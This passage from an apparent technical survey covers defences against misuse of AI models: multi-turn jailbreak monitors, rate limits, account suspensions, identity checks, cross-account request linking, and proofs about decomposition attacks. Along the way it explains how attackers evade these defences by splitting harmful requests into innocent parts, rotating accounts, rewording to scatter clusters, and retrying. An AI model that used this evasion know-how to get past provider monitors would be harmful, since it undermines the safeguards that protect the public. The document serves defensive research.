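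$$S_1(t) = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_0, \mathbf{e}_t),$$

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as the subject moves away. It measures distance, not danger. Someone who starts with a recipe and ends with holiday plans has drifted a long way, while an attacker who stays on one subject hasn't.

The accumulation signal records what the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. Every type has a list of attributes. For a person, these are name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each disclosed attribute adds between 0.05 and 0.35 to the weight $w_k$ of entity $k$, depending on how confidential it is. If $a_k$ is the share of the list disclosed so far, the signal is

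$$S_2(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, a_k^2}{\sum_k w_k^{\max}}.$$

Squaring $a_k$ makes the last pieces of a profile count more than the first. If all six attributes are equally sensitive, three of them give a score of 0.125 and all six give 1. This suits privacy, where harmless facts can add up to a profile of someone. Instructions for a weapon may not name any person or place, so a provider would need a different list of attributes to detect them, perhaps the steps of a process.

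The refusal signal is the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's refusals over the last six turns, with the sign reversed. If the model refused in the first, second and fourth of those turns and complied in the others, the slope is −0.2 and the signal is +0.2. The signal can't react until the window holds enough turns, and it stays flat if the attacker never provokes a refusal. The version the team tested recognises refusals by keywords.

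The simple fusion puts the drift and refusal signals on a scale from 0 to 1, marked here with a tilde, and takes a weighted average:

$$\text{CRA}(t) = 0.35\,\tilde S_1(t) + 0.45\,S_2(t) + 0.20\,\tilde S_3(t).$$

Mishra and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network, CRA-Net, which has about 52,000 parameters and updates its state at every turn. Its inputs are the three signals and several other features, including the turn number, the length of each answer and the score from an existing turn filter. Unlike a fixed average, it can learn how these inputs interact, for example that drift matters more when disclosures are also rising.

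### The test results and their problems

Mishra and colleagues report most results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means harmless conversations tend to score higher. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a monitor with an excellent AUROC can still have a useless threshold.

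On CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations, the simple fusion had an AUROC of 0.9999. But all 750 gradual attacks in the collection have three user turns and all 1,050 other conversations have one, so counting the turns is enough to score 1.0. Many of the single-turn conversations are also direct attacks, so the test doesn't compare harmful conversations with harmless ones. When the team compared the same 750 attacks with 132 harmless conversations of three turns each, the fusion's AUROC fell to 0.083, because the harmless users changed the subject more often, which raised their drift scores. The threshold chosen on CoSafe had also flagged every one of 120 ordinary conversations. Mishra and colleagues report these problems themselves and treat CoSafe only as a diagnostic.

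They built a benchmark to remove this confound. Every conversation has eight user turns, and each attack has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. On the first version, v0.1, the simple fusion scored 0.598. For v0.2, they used GPT-4o-mini to reword the templates behind the conversations. The paper's introduction reports a fusion score of about 0.60 on v0.2, but its detailed results give 0.569 with three kinds of attack and 0.523 with five. With the threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, the fusion also flagged 72.5% of the harmless conversations in the three-kind version. One reason was that the harmless counterparts in the privacy tests were about famous people such as Marie Curie, whose names and places raised the accumulation signal more than the attackers' fictional targets did.

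CRA-Net did better, but it had partly learned the wording of the templates, and its score fell from 0.993 on v0.1 to 0.829 on v0.2. A variant trained to ignore the kind of attack scored 0.919 on both. CRA-Net did worse still on new kinds of attack, averaging 0.628 when the team trained it on four kinds and tested it on the fifth. With split requests held out, it scored 0.339, which is worse than guessing.

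One test used 972 conversations written by people, each with three user turns: 750 attacks from CoSafe and 222 harmless chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared. CRA-Net, trained only on the synthetic benchmark, scored 0.919. Given the full transcript, Llama Guard 3 1B scored 0.695 and the smallest Qwen3Guard scored 0.997.

The attacks and the harmless chats have equal numbers of turns, but they come from different collections. Any difference in style or answer length can therefore help a detector tell them apart, and CRA-Net receives answer length as an input. When its threshold was set to catch 90% of attacks on the synthetic benchmark, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the attacks written by people, despite the AUROC of 0.919, and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats.

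Some of the paper's figures also contradict each other. At the threshold that catches 90% of attacks, Qwen3Guard reportedly flags every harmless chat in the human test, which is incompatible with an AUROC of 0.997 if the threshold was chosen correctly. The variant of CRA-Net flags all 1,000 ordinary chats in a sample at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The higher threshold also appears to catch more attacks, 100% against 90%, which is impossible if both results come from the same scores. Even if the false-alarm figures are right, such a small margin would be unlikely to hold if the traffic changed.

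The evidence against the simple fusion is stronger than the evidence for CRA-Net. The fusion failed on several datasets because of how its signals work, while CRA-Net did best on the tests where a detector could most easily have learned something irrelevant.

### Reading the full transcript

Another approach is to give the whole conversation to a capable language model and ask for a verdict. GPT-4o-mini scored an AUROC of 1.000 this way on Mishra and colleagues' benchmark. They rule it out for live use because of the delay of one to three seconds, the cost and the need to send conversations to another company. But they estimate the cost at only $0.0003 per conversation. At that rate, checking the transcript after every exchange would cost the provider with 10 million exchanges a day about $3,000 a day, which a company of that size could afford. A provider can also run such a model itself.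 In the team's timings, calculating the three supposedly light signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, while Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds for the whole transcript.

Reading a whole conversation takes more computation as it gets longer. In a standard transformer, every token can attend to every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens and requires about 38 million comparisons per layer. Rereading it from the start after every message would mean processing 76,800 tokens in total, though a provider can avoid most of that by keeping earlier computations in memory.

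In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler process a conversation in two stages to reduce computation. An encoder first turns each message into a summary vector. Processing the messages separately cuts the encoder's comparisons to a twenty-fourth. A smaller transformer then relates the summaries to each other and can also use individual words where it needs detail.

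They tested the system on 14,038 conversations:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage transformer | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same encoder, summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The second row is the most informative because it differs from the first only in how the system combines the messages. Averaging dilutes the few revealing messages, as it did for probes on long documents. The comparison with Claude is less fair, since Hu and colleagues trained their system on 98,626 conversations that resemble the test conversations in source and attack type, although they removed duplicates and close overlaps. Besides the short window, the different model may have contributed to the low score in the last row.

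The system keeps only the latest 24 messages and at most 256 tokens of each, so it would miss a request deep inside a long document. The paper defines early detection but doesn't measure it, and the reported model decides once the conversation is complete up to the last user message. The false-positive rate of 2.8% is too high for blocking live traffic, but it would be acceptable for choosing which conversations to send to a slower check.

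### Acting on the score

The conversation score can change how strictly the aggregator treats the next exchange. If the conversation score and the score for the next exchange are both log-likelihood ratios and rest on separate evidence, the aggregator can add them. In the earlier three-filter example, two of the three filters had to flag an exchange to reach the threshold of 4.6. After three turns worth 0.8 each, the conversation contributes 2.4, and a flag from C alone is enough to block. After four turns, a flag from A alone is also enough, and after six, any single flag is. However, if the same filters produced the turn scores, their errors overlap and the aggregator should give the conversation score less weight.

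A high score can also send the next exchange straight to the second stage of a cascade, even if the first-stage filter clears it. This is probably the best first response, because it uses only a little computing time and a harmless user won't notice it.

Mishra and colleagues propose a response that escalates in steps. The system first warns the user and asks what they are trying to do. It then adds obstacles, such as a confirmation or a further login check, before moving the conversation to a more cautious model. If the risk persists, it closes the conversation and saves a record for review. They suggest lifting restrictions only after the score has stayed low for some time, so that one harmless message doesn't undo them.

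Some interventions work only if the monitor finishes in time. SpecGuard holds back each answer until it has checked the rules. This lets it stop the answer that completes a harmful pattern, but it also prevents streaming.

Few reviewers can read a hundred turns for every alarm, so the most useful output for human review is a short list of the turns that raised the score. SpecGuard produces such a list directly, and a provider that keeps a running sum can show the turns that added the most to it.

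Closing a conversation does little by itself to stop a user, who can open a new one where the score starts again at zero. *Magnet* (2026) criticises conversation monitors for discarding the history when a conversation closes. The provider can carry part of the score over to the account and count it towards a suspension, but a user can avoid this by spreading the task over several accounts.

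## Rate limits and account suspensions

A provider that keeps a score for each account can limit how often someone tries again, or suspend the account to stop them from trying at all. These measures reduce the number of attempts, whereas a filter only lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds.

### The token bucket

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, part of the documentation for its programming interface, names the token bucket as the company's method. The "tokens" here are permits to send a request and have nothing to do with the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The procedure has four steps:

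1. Each account has a bucket that starts full and holds at most $C$ permits.
2. New permits arrive at a steady rate of $r$ per second until the bucket is full.
3. Each request takes out one permit, and the provider processes it.
4. If the bucket is empty, the provider rejects the request.

The provider only has to store the number of permits $B$ and the time of the last update. When a request arrives $\Delta t$ seconds later, it computes

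$$B_{\text{new}} = \min(C,\; B + r\,\Delta t).$$

An account can therefore send at most $C + rT$ requests in any period of $T$ seconds. If $C$ is 10 and $r$ is one new permit a second, the limit is 70 requests in the first minute and 60 in each minute after it. A counter that resets every minute is simpler, but it lets a user send 60 requests just before the reset and 60 more just after. Anthropic warns developers that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can fail even if the total for the minute is low.

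The same method works for text tokens if each request takes as many permits as it has tokens. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. An account that exceeds one of them gets an error message with the name of the limit and a waiting time.

### What to count

Rate limits can count requests, which is simplest, or text tokens, which reflect computing load better because a request can be a single line or a whole book. Both kinds of limit protect the provider's machines, but neither separates attackers from customers very well. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers made 198,000 attempts on the probe-first system in just over 1,700 hours. That is less than two attempts per minute, so a cap of 60 a minute would hardly have slowed them down. Lowering the cap would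 stop a programmer's coding agent, or a company that sorts thousands of documents overnight, well before it slowed someone who rewrites prompts by hand.

Volume caps are more useful when the harm requires many queries, as in distillation, where someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attacker by the number of queries they can send and the number of different prompts they have. Quotas and rate limits restrict the number of queries, but even here a cap can be too loose. The attacker in the paper's basic test collected one answer to each of 5,231 maths problems, which would take less than an hour and a half at 60 requests a minute.

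Counting only flagged requests separates attackers from ordinary users much better. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because the others might have been using the test access for something else. Everyone they counted therefore triggered the filters at more than 100 times the 0.05% rate of ordinary traffic. This comparison is partly circular, because the 5% cutoff also excludes any attacker who rarely triggered a filter.

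A provider can also use a token bucket for flags. Suppose the bucket holds 10 permits, each flag removes one, and a new permit arrives every three days. A harmless user who has 100 exchanges a day, 0.05% of them flagged, uses one permit every 20 days and is very unlikely to reach the limit. An attacker who works at the testers' pace and triggers a filter on 5% of attempts empties the bucket in under two hours.

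Without refills, the same harmless user would lose the account after about 200 days. But refills also let a patient attacker safely make about 20 attempts every three days. Conversation monitors that discard old turns have the same weakness. Refilling one permit every ten days would limit the attacker to two attempts a day and still leave the harmless user enough permits to keep the account.

A fixed allowance doesn't suit heavy users. A harmless user who makes 1,000 exchanges a day gets a flag every two days, which is faster than either refill rate replaces permits. Anthropic sets its ordinary limits per organisation, and an organisation with 100,000 requests a day would collect about 50 false flags daily. So the allowance has to grow with traffic, for example to one flag per 500 requests. An attacker could then send harmless requests to raise their allowance, but if the filter flags 5%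 of attempts, they would have to pay for about 32 harmless requests per attempt.

An operator also can't tell from the number of flags what caused them. An attacker with a 5% flag rate is over $10^{15}$ times as likely to get ten flags in 200 requests as an ordinary user with a rate of 0.05%, but only about 26 times as likely as a biologist whose work triggers a filter on 2% of requests. Since biologists far outnumber people trying to build weapons, most accounts with such a record could still belong to biologists.

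A cap on flags also fails to count attacks that get past every filter, because they produce no flags. The cap therefore makes it harder to search for a jailbreak but not to use one that already works, unless a slower offline check adds the missing flags later.

### The odds over many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one success is

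$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, the probability of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 50% after about 700. At the testers' pace, 700 attempts take six hours. A cap of 100 attempts a day would spread them over a week, but a patient attacker would eventually succeed unless the provider closed the account.

Real success rates can rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, roughly 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. After 100 adaptive attempts, the success rate was around 5–6%, but it would have been 9.5% if the attempts were independent. Rounding alone could explain this difference, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.055% could be reported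 as "roughly 0.1%" and would give 5.4% after 100 independent attempts.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that 3.1% of single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, and 20.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. The formula predicts 38% for 15 attempts, and rounding can't explain the difference.

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder to break than others. Suppose attempts succeed one time in 70 against 7% of targets and never succeed against the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts on each target break only 5.3% of them, and no number of attempts can break more than 7%. For a given average success rate, differences between targets always reduce the share broken after many attempts.

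The formula can also underestimate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Providers should therefore measure the success rate after several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the rate at one. A success rate for prompt injection also doesn't measure how often attackers obtain weapons advice.

### How many accounts an attack needs

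If accounts are easy to replace, suspending one only makes the attacker open another. Suppose an attack takes $N$ attempts, the filters flag a share $q$ of them, and the provider suspends each account at its $K$th flag. On average, the attacker then needs

$$A = \frac{Nq}{K}$$

accounts.

Anthropic's test gives a rough value for $N$. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one "high-risk vulnerability", which Cunningham's team define as an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table assumes that accounts are suspended after 10 flags. Its last column gives the price per account at which the attack would cost $30,000, the upper limit for the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example.

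| Attempts flagged | Attempts per account | Accounts needed | Price that uses up $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 99 | $303 |
| 5% | 200 | 990 | $30 |
| 50% | 20 | 9,900 | $3 |
| 90% | 11 | about 17,800 | $1.70 |

An attacker whose attempts are flagged 90% of the time needs 18 times as many accounts as one flagged 5% of the time to make the same number of attempts. Better detection therefore makes attacks harder in two ways, because more attempts fail and each account lasts for fewer attempts before suspension.

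The value of $N$ is very uncertain because it rests on a single success. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 36,000 attempts to nearly 8 million. The 198,000 attempts also came from many people using different methods, so they don't measure how one person learns. The testers had permission to attack, so they had little reason to avoid flags. Someone who expected to lose an account after ten flags would probably make fewer attempts and prepare each one more carefully.

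The formula also assumes that flags never expire. With the bucket that gains a permit every three days, an attacker with a 5% flag rate could make the 198,000 attempts over a year with only about 80 accounts and lose none of them.

Another assumption is that suspension immediately follows the tenth flag. If it comes eight working hours later, the attacker makes about 930 more attempts on each account at the testers' pace, and needs about 175 accounts instead of 990. An automatic temporary suspension is therefore much more effective than a ban that waits for a reviewer. The calculation also treats accounts as unrelated, although a provider that recognises one person behind several accounts can close them together.

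### The price of a new account

Opening accounts takes time as well as money. If each account takes 20 minutes, 990 accounts take 330 hours and 17,800 take nearly 6,000 hours. To measure this time, Clymer and colleagues suggest having a separate team look for ways around the identity checks and having experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't try.

None of this proves that accounts are expensive in practice, and there is evidence that people get around access rules on a large scale. Libon's team cite an allegation by OpenAI that the Chinese developer DeepSeek sent queries through disguised third-party routers to avoid detection. The Russian trade publication Sostav, describing Anthropic's stock-market filing in *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, reports that users who broke the access rules accounted for 5–7% of revenue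 from January to September 2026, or $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion. The violations include unauthorised resale and use in countries where Claude is officially unavailable. Anthropic explained that finding and blocking these users takes time, and that they keep paying until they are blocked.

Resale also makes flags harder to interpret. If 50 people share an account, their flags add up, and one attacker can make the others lose access. But an attacker who buys a small share of several such accounts can hide among the other users' harmless requests.

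### Steps before a ban

A provider that suspends accounts at the tenth flag can respond more mildly to the first nine. The mildest response is a delay. If the wait starts at one minute and doubles with each flag, ten flags add up to 17 hours of waiting. The delay hardly affects a biologist who gets one flag a week, provided the wait goes back to one minute after a period without flags. It's less effective against someone with many accounts, who can use one while the others are delayed.

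The provider can also disable only the most dangerous features. Anthropic can stop Claude from operating a computer for accounts that show signs of misuse, while leaving ordinary chat available. Another option is to switch to a weaker model, as with Fable 5. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had agreed to disclose when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. Without a notice, an honest user can't tell that the answer came from a weaker model and has no reason to object.

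In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the provider temporarily suspends users before warning them. Warning them first would give honest users a chance to explain themselves or change how they ask. Attackers would learn that the provider had noticed them whether it warned or suspended them first.

Reports to authorities need the strongest evidence. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child abuse material. About five in six concerned uploads that matched known material, which leaves little doubt about the content. Weapons research is harder to judge. An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic chặn các nỗ lực sử dụng AI phục vụ nghiên cứu*, a Vietnamese newspaper summary of Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, describes a request for help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. The filters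 blocked the request, but Anthropic noted that such work can also help to develop vaccines. Anthropic generally closed violating accounts and shared information with authorities and industry partners.

### Identity checks and verified access

Identity checks make it harder to open a new account. NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data* describes a rule from July 2026 that lets Anthropic ask some users for an identity document and a photo or video of their face. The stated aim is to give people whose accounts are flagged for possible fraud a way to appeal instead of losing access outright.

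Limiting the check to suspicious accounts spares most users, but an attacker can use each new account freely until it attracts attention. Checking everyone at registration would close this gap but greatly reduce privacy. Vineet Kumar of the CyberPeace Foundation told NDTV that collecting such documents concentrates sensitive information and raises questions about storage and redress. Some users with good reason to stay anonymous would probably leave.

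Verified access reserves the strictest checks for the most dangerous capabilities. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic reopened its most powerful model, Mythos 5, only to US organisations that the federal government had approved. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved customers. An attacker who can open many ordinary accounts can't easily set up hundreds of approved organisations.

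Verification also helps the provider interpret flags. Ten flags from a virology laboratory that the provider has vetted are weaker evidence of misuse than ten from an unknown account, so the laboratory can have a larger allowance. The laboratory also has more to lose from a suspension, since regaining approval may take months. However, an attacker who takes over its account gains its access and allowance, so the provider still needs to watch for sudden changes in how each customer uses the model.

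### Wrongful suspensions and appeals

A user whose account is wrongly suspended can lose months of stored work, whereas a wrongly blocked answer wastes a few minutes. Suspensions are becoming much more common. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million, or about 63,000 a day, in the first half of 2026.

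Few of these bans can involve weapons. Anthropic counts violations of its terms of service and regional rules as well as dangerous requests, and it doesn't publish a breakdown. The 2025 pages mentioned only the usage policy, so the figures may not be fully comparable. But the broader wording already applied to the 1.45 million figure, so it can't explain the nearly eightfold rise that followed.

In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them, about 10.6%. In the three previous half-years, they won between about 3% and 4%. The successful appeals amount to 0.37% of all bans, but most banned users never appealed. If the company had been wrong as often about those users as about the ones who appealed, it would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in total. The real number is probably well below that, because people with a good case have more reason to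 appeal. Neither figure measures the error rate, since reviewers can reject valid appeals.

A provider could measure the error rate by having people review a random sample of bans, whether or not the users appealed. A sample of 1,000 would estimate an error rate near 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. The review would also show which rule causes most of the mistakes, so the provider could correct that rule instead of reversing bans one by one.

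In October 2026, *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案*, a sensational Chinese article by ASI 启示录, collected complaints from suspended users. One developer reported losing a paid account without warning and receiving a refusal that named no specific rule. Another reported that a whole team had lost two weeks of work. These complaints are unverified and come from people with a grievance, but they point to two inexpensive improvements.

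A provider can tell a suspended user which broad rule they are accused of breaking, such as the ban on resale or on weapons research, so that an honest user can respond. This gives an attacker little new information, since Anthropic's API already names the category of most blocked requests. The provider can still withhold the scores and the requests that raised them.

The provider could also let suspended users read and download their earlier work while an appeal is pending, withholding only the exchanges that led to the suspension. This would spare a wrongly suspended team much of the damage without giving an attacker any new answers.

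Appeals also need enough reviewers. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in early 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 370 hours a day, or the work of nearly 50 people. A large company can afford this, but a provider that lowers its flag limit should expect more suspensions and more appeals. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide each appeal, with access to the conversation and not just the number of flags.

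## Linking requests across sessions and accounts

A provider that suspends accounts after ten flags stops an attacker only if it counts all ten against the same person. Conversation monitors can also miss an attack that is split across accounts. In the earlier example, an attack that adds 0.8 per turn sets off the alarm at turn 7. If the attacker sends four of those turns from one account and three from another, the two sums reach only 3.2 and 2.4, below the threshold of 5.

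Linking unrelated requests causes the opposite error. Suppose a provider treats everyone on a university's network as one user. Seventeen toxicology students who each ask one question worth 0.3 then bring the sum to 5.1 and set off the alarm, although none of them has done anything unusual.

### Evidence that requests belong together

A linkable group is the set of requests that a provider can tell belong to one user. Providers usually start with the account, because every request comes from an account. But one person can hold many accounts, a reseller's account can serve many people, and a stolen account mixes the owner's requests with the thief's.

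Payment details can link accounts that look separate, such as ten accounts that use the same card, but a company card may cover hundreds of employees. Timing gives weaker evidence, such as one account becoming inactive whenever another becomes active. Routing, the network path by which a request arrives, can reveal a shared address, but this proves little because many people use the same offices, universities and privacy services. The content of requests can also link accounts if requests from one continue work begun on another.

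Attackers can avoid most of these links with some effort. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, point out that someone who rotates accounts must keep setting up new ones with different payment or verification methods, and that the rotation may look unusual. They also suggest that providers could one day rely on the checks that banks must make on their customers.

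False links multiply quickly because there are so many possible pairs of accounts. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. A test that wrongly links one pair in a million would create 500,000 false links, and each account would appear in one of them on average. If there were 750,000 false links, scattered at random, following them from account to account would join more than half of all accounts into one group. A provider should therefore match its response to the strength of the evidence. A weak link may justify sending a request to a slower filter, but suspending ten accounts together requires much stronger evidence.

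### Judging the user instead of the prompt

Brown, Sabbaghi and their co-authors measured how much it helps to link a user's requests correctly. Their test set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, consists mainly of 50 biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak, unguarded models get wrong. Splitting the questions into innocent-looking parts raised the share that GPT-5 helped to answer correctly from 1.3% to about 51%. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of the correct answers.

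For the detection test, the team compared parts of the refused questions with parts of questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge whose questions leading models almost never refuse. Llama Guard 3, reading one prompt at a time, had an AUROC of 0.60 on the parts, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. After training on a fifth of the data, including examples of split questions, it reached 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks, so the split questions remained harder to detect.

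The team then judged users instead of individual prompts. Reading only each user's latest prompts failed because an attacker could send harmless requests until the revealing ones were no longer among those read. So the team kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model read them together. This raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B. The larger model probably improved more because it is better at working out how the prompts relate.

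Keeping the worst prompts helped most when the attacker mixed harmful prompts with many harmless ones. With one harmful prompt in 1,000 and a threshold that caught 90% of attacks, 0.3% of flags were correct when prompts were judged one at a time, compared with 13.9% when users were judged. The other 86.1% is the share of flags that were wrong, which the paper mislabels a false-positive rate. On ordinary traffic, where attackers are rarer, an even larger share would be wrong.

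An AUROC of 0.86 can also leave most attackers undetected when the threshold is set to flag few harmless users. If the scores of attackers and harmless users followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless users would catch only about 6% of attackers, and one that wrongly flagged 1% would catch about 21%. The test also assumes that the provider can trace every request to the right person.

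### Clustering transcripts across accounts

A provider can do without that assumption by looking for requests that resemble each other, whichever accounts they come from. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this while requests arrive:

1. An ordinary filter gives the request and its context a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
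2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers $e_t$ that represents its meaning.
3. The monitor compares $e_t$ with the centre $c_j$ of each existing cluster. If the highest similarity, $\max_j \langle e_t, c_j\rangle$, reaches a threshold, the request joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. If their scores add up to enough, or if the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and allows or refuses the new one.

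Comparing each request with the cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier transcript. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay because the language model read only a small fraction of them.

The team tested the monitor on cyberattacks spread over many accounts and hidden in simulated traffic from coding agents and chatbots. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests. With ten harmless conversations for each attack conversation, a monitor that judged each context separately caught 75.0% of attacks and refused 2.72% of harmless conversations. The clustering monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks and refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the monitor that judged each context separately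 caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%.

These improvements are real, but they come at false-positive rates that few products could tolerate. Attacks also made up a share of the simulated traffic about a thousand times that in the earlier example of 100 harmful exchanges among 10 million. The team found that the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew very large.

Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters and delay the check. The team responded by searching several related clusters instead of only the nearest one. The testers also reused variants of the same jailbreak under different user names, so the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks it hadn't been designed to catch. Real attackers may be just as repetitive, at least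 until they learn that providers look for repetition.

A cluster shows only that requests are about similar things, not that they come from the same person. Forty students with the same security assignment would form a tight cluster, and so would forty accounts run by one attacker.

### Two worlds with the same log

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, ask what any monitor can achieve when the attacker leaves no trace connecting the accounts. They distinguish the linkable group from the access coalition, a hidden group of requests whose answers all reach one party that can combine them. One coalition may spread over many linkable groups, and a shared account may contain several coalitions.

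Suppose a harmful task needs the answers to three requests, each harmless alone, and three new accounts send one request each. The accounts may all belong to one attacker, who combines the answers, or to three strangers who never meet. The provider's log contains the same texts, accounts and times in both cases, so any policy makes the same decisions in both. If the policy allows all three requests, someone assembles the harmful result only in the first case.

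A better filter can't distinguish the two worlds, because classifier scores, embeddings, activations and the model's draft answers all derive from the same requests and are therefore the same in both. Sun and colleagues prove this for any signal that the provider computes from the request log. Identifying who combines the answers requires evidence from outside that log.

### What an ideal defender can achieve

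The provider can still block some of the requests, but this also hurts harmless users who want the same things. Sun and colleagues calculate the best trade-off for an ideal defender, who knows exactly what each request provides and which linkable group it belongs to. They first assume that the attacker follows a fixed plan and never retries.

Imagine that each of the attacker's requests is hidden among harmless requests for the same piece of work, with nothing to distinguish it. To be sure of stopping a task, the defender has to block every request for one of its pieces. The cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest harmless users want. Let $D$ be the number of harmless requests for these cheapest pieces, added up over all tasks. If the defender may block $B$ harmless requests on average, the lowest success rate it can guarantee for every task is

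$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{B}{D}\right).$$

In the team's data, $D$ is 1,998 out of 11,393 harmless requests. If the defender can block at most 1% of harmless requests, or about 114, the attacker still succeeds about 94% of the time. The defender's best strategy is to choose 6% of attacks at random and block the pieces that disrupt the fewest harmless requests.

This result assumes that harmless users also arrive through new accounts that the provider can't recognise. If the harmless requests for a piece keep coming from the same established accounts, the defender can let those accounts through and block newcomers. On the same data, this stops every attack and blocks only about 0.8% of harmless requests. Sun and colleagues also sampled 800 arrangements between these extremes. When the defender blocked newcomers but could block at most 1% of harmless requests, attackers had a median success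 rate of 80%, and in nine in ten arrangements the rate was between 36% and 91%.

A provider might protect a specialised capability quite well if nearly all legitimate demand comes from a few known laboratories. It would find it much harder to protect ordinary programming help, which strangers request from new accounts every day.

Retries remove most of the advantage of the favourable case. Let $R$ be the number of attempts allowed for each piece, $\beta$ the share of harmless requests that the defender blocks and $d$ the share of harmless requests that concern the cheapest pieces. The lowest achievable success rate becomes

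$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\beta}{d\,[R-(R-1)\beta]}\right).$$

With $d$ at 0.8% and $\beta$ at 1%, the rate is zero for one attempt, 37% for two and 92% for sixteen. To keep the attacker from getting a piece, the defender has to block every attempt at it. Harmless users who want the same piece also retry, and each of their blocked attempts uses up part of the allowance.

The formula counts every blocked request as a loss. Sun and colleagues also prove that if the provider counts only the harmless users who never get an answer, the best trade-off stays the same however many retries there are. A provider willing to refuse all newcomers a small set of capabilities can therefore keep its protection, though trying again would not help an honest newcomer.

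Feedback gives the attacker a further advantage. Each request that passes or fails helps them learn which ways of asking work. If the best way of asking for piece $i$ passes with probability $r_i$, and attempts are independent, the chance of getting every piece within $R$ attempts each is

$$\prod_i \left[1-(1-r_i)^R\right].$$

For a task with four pieces that each pass half the time, the chance that all four have passed is 6% after one attempt at each, 88% after five and 99.6% after ten. It approaches certainty with more attempts unless at least one piece never passes. When the attacker's requests look like everyone else's, the defender can't always block a piece without also refusing it to harmless users. The defender can't learn from blocks as the attacker does, because the defender can't tell whether a block stopped an attacker or a customer. Sun and colleagues conclude that once attackers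 can retry and learn, no policy can keep both the denial rate and the success rate low without further evidence.

### The test on 91 tasks

To test this, the team built 91 programming tasks with a harmful purpose and ran them only in an isolated environment. Commercial models refused every task when asked directly, and a local model couldn't complete any of them alone. The tasks needed 365 pieces in total, and a guarded model supplied each one on request. The 11,393 matched harmless requests were for the same pieces, and their answers passed the same automatic tests. In repeated runs, the team varied which of the matching requests the attacker used, so no policy could succeed by recognising particular wording.

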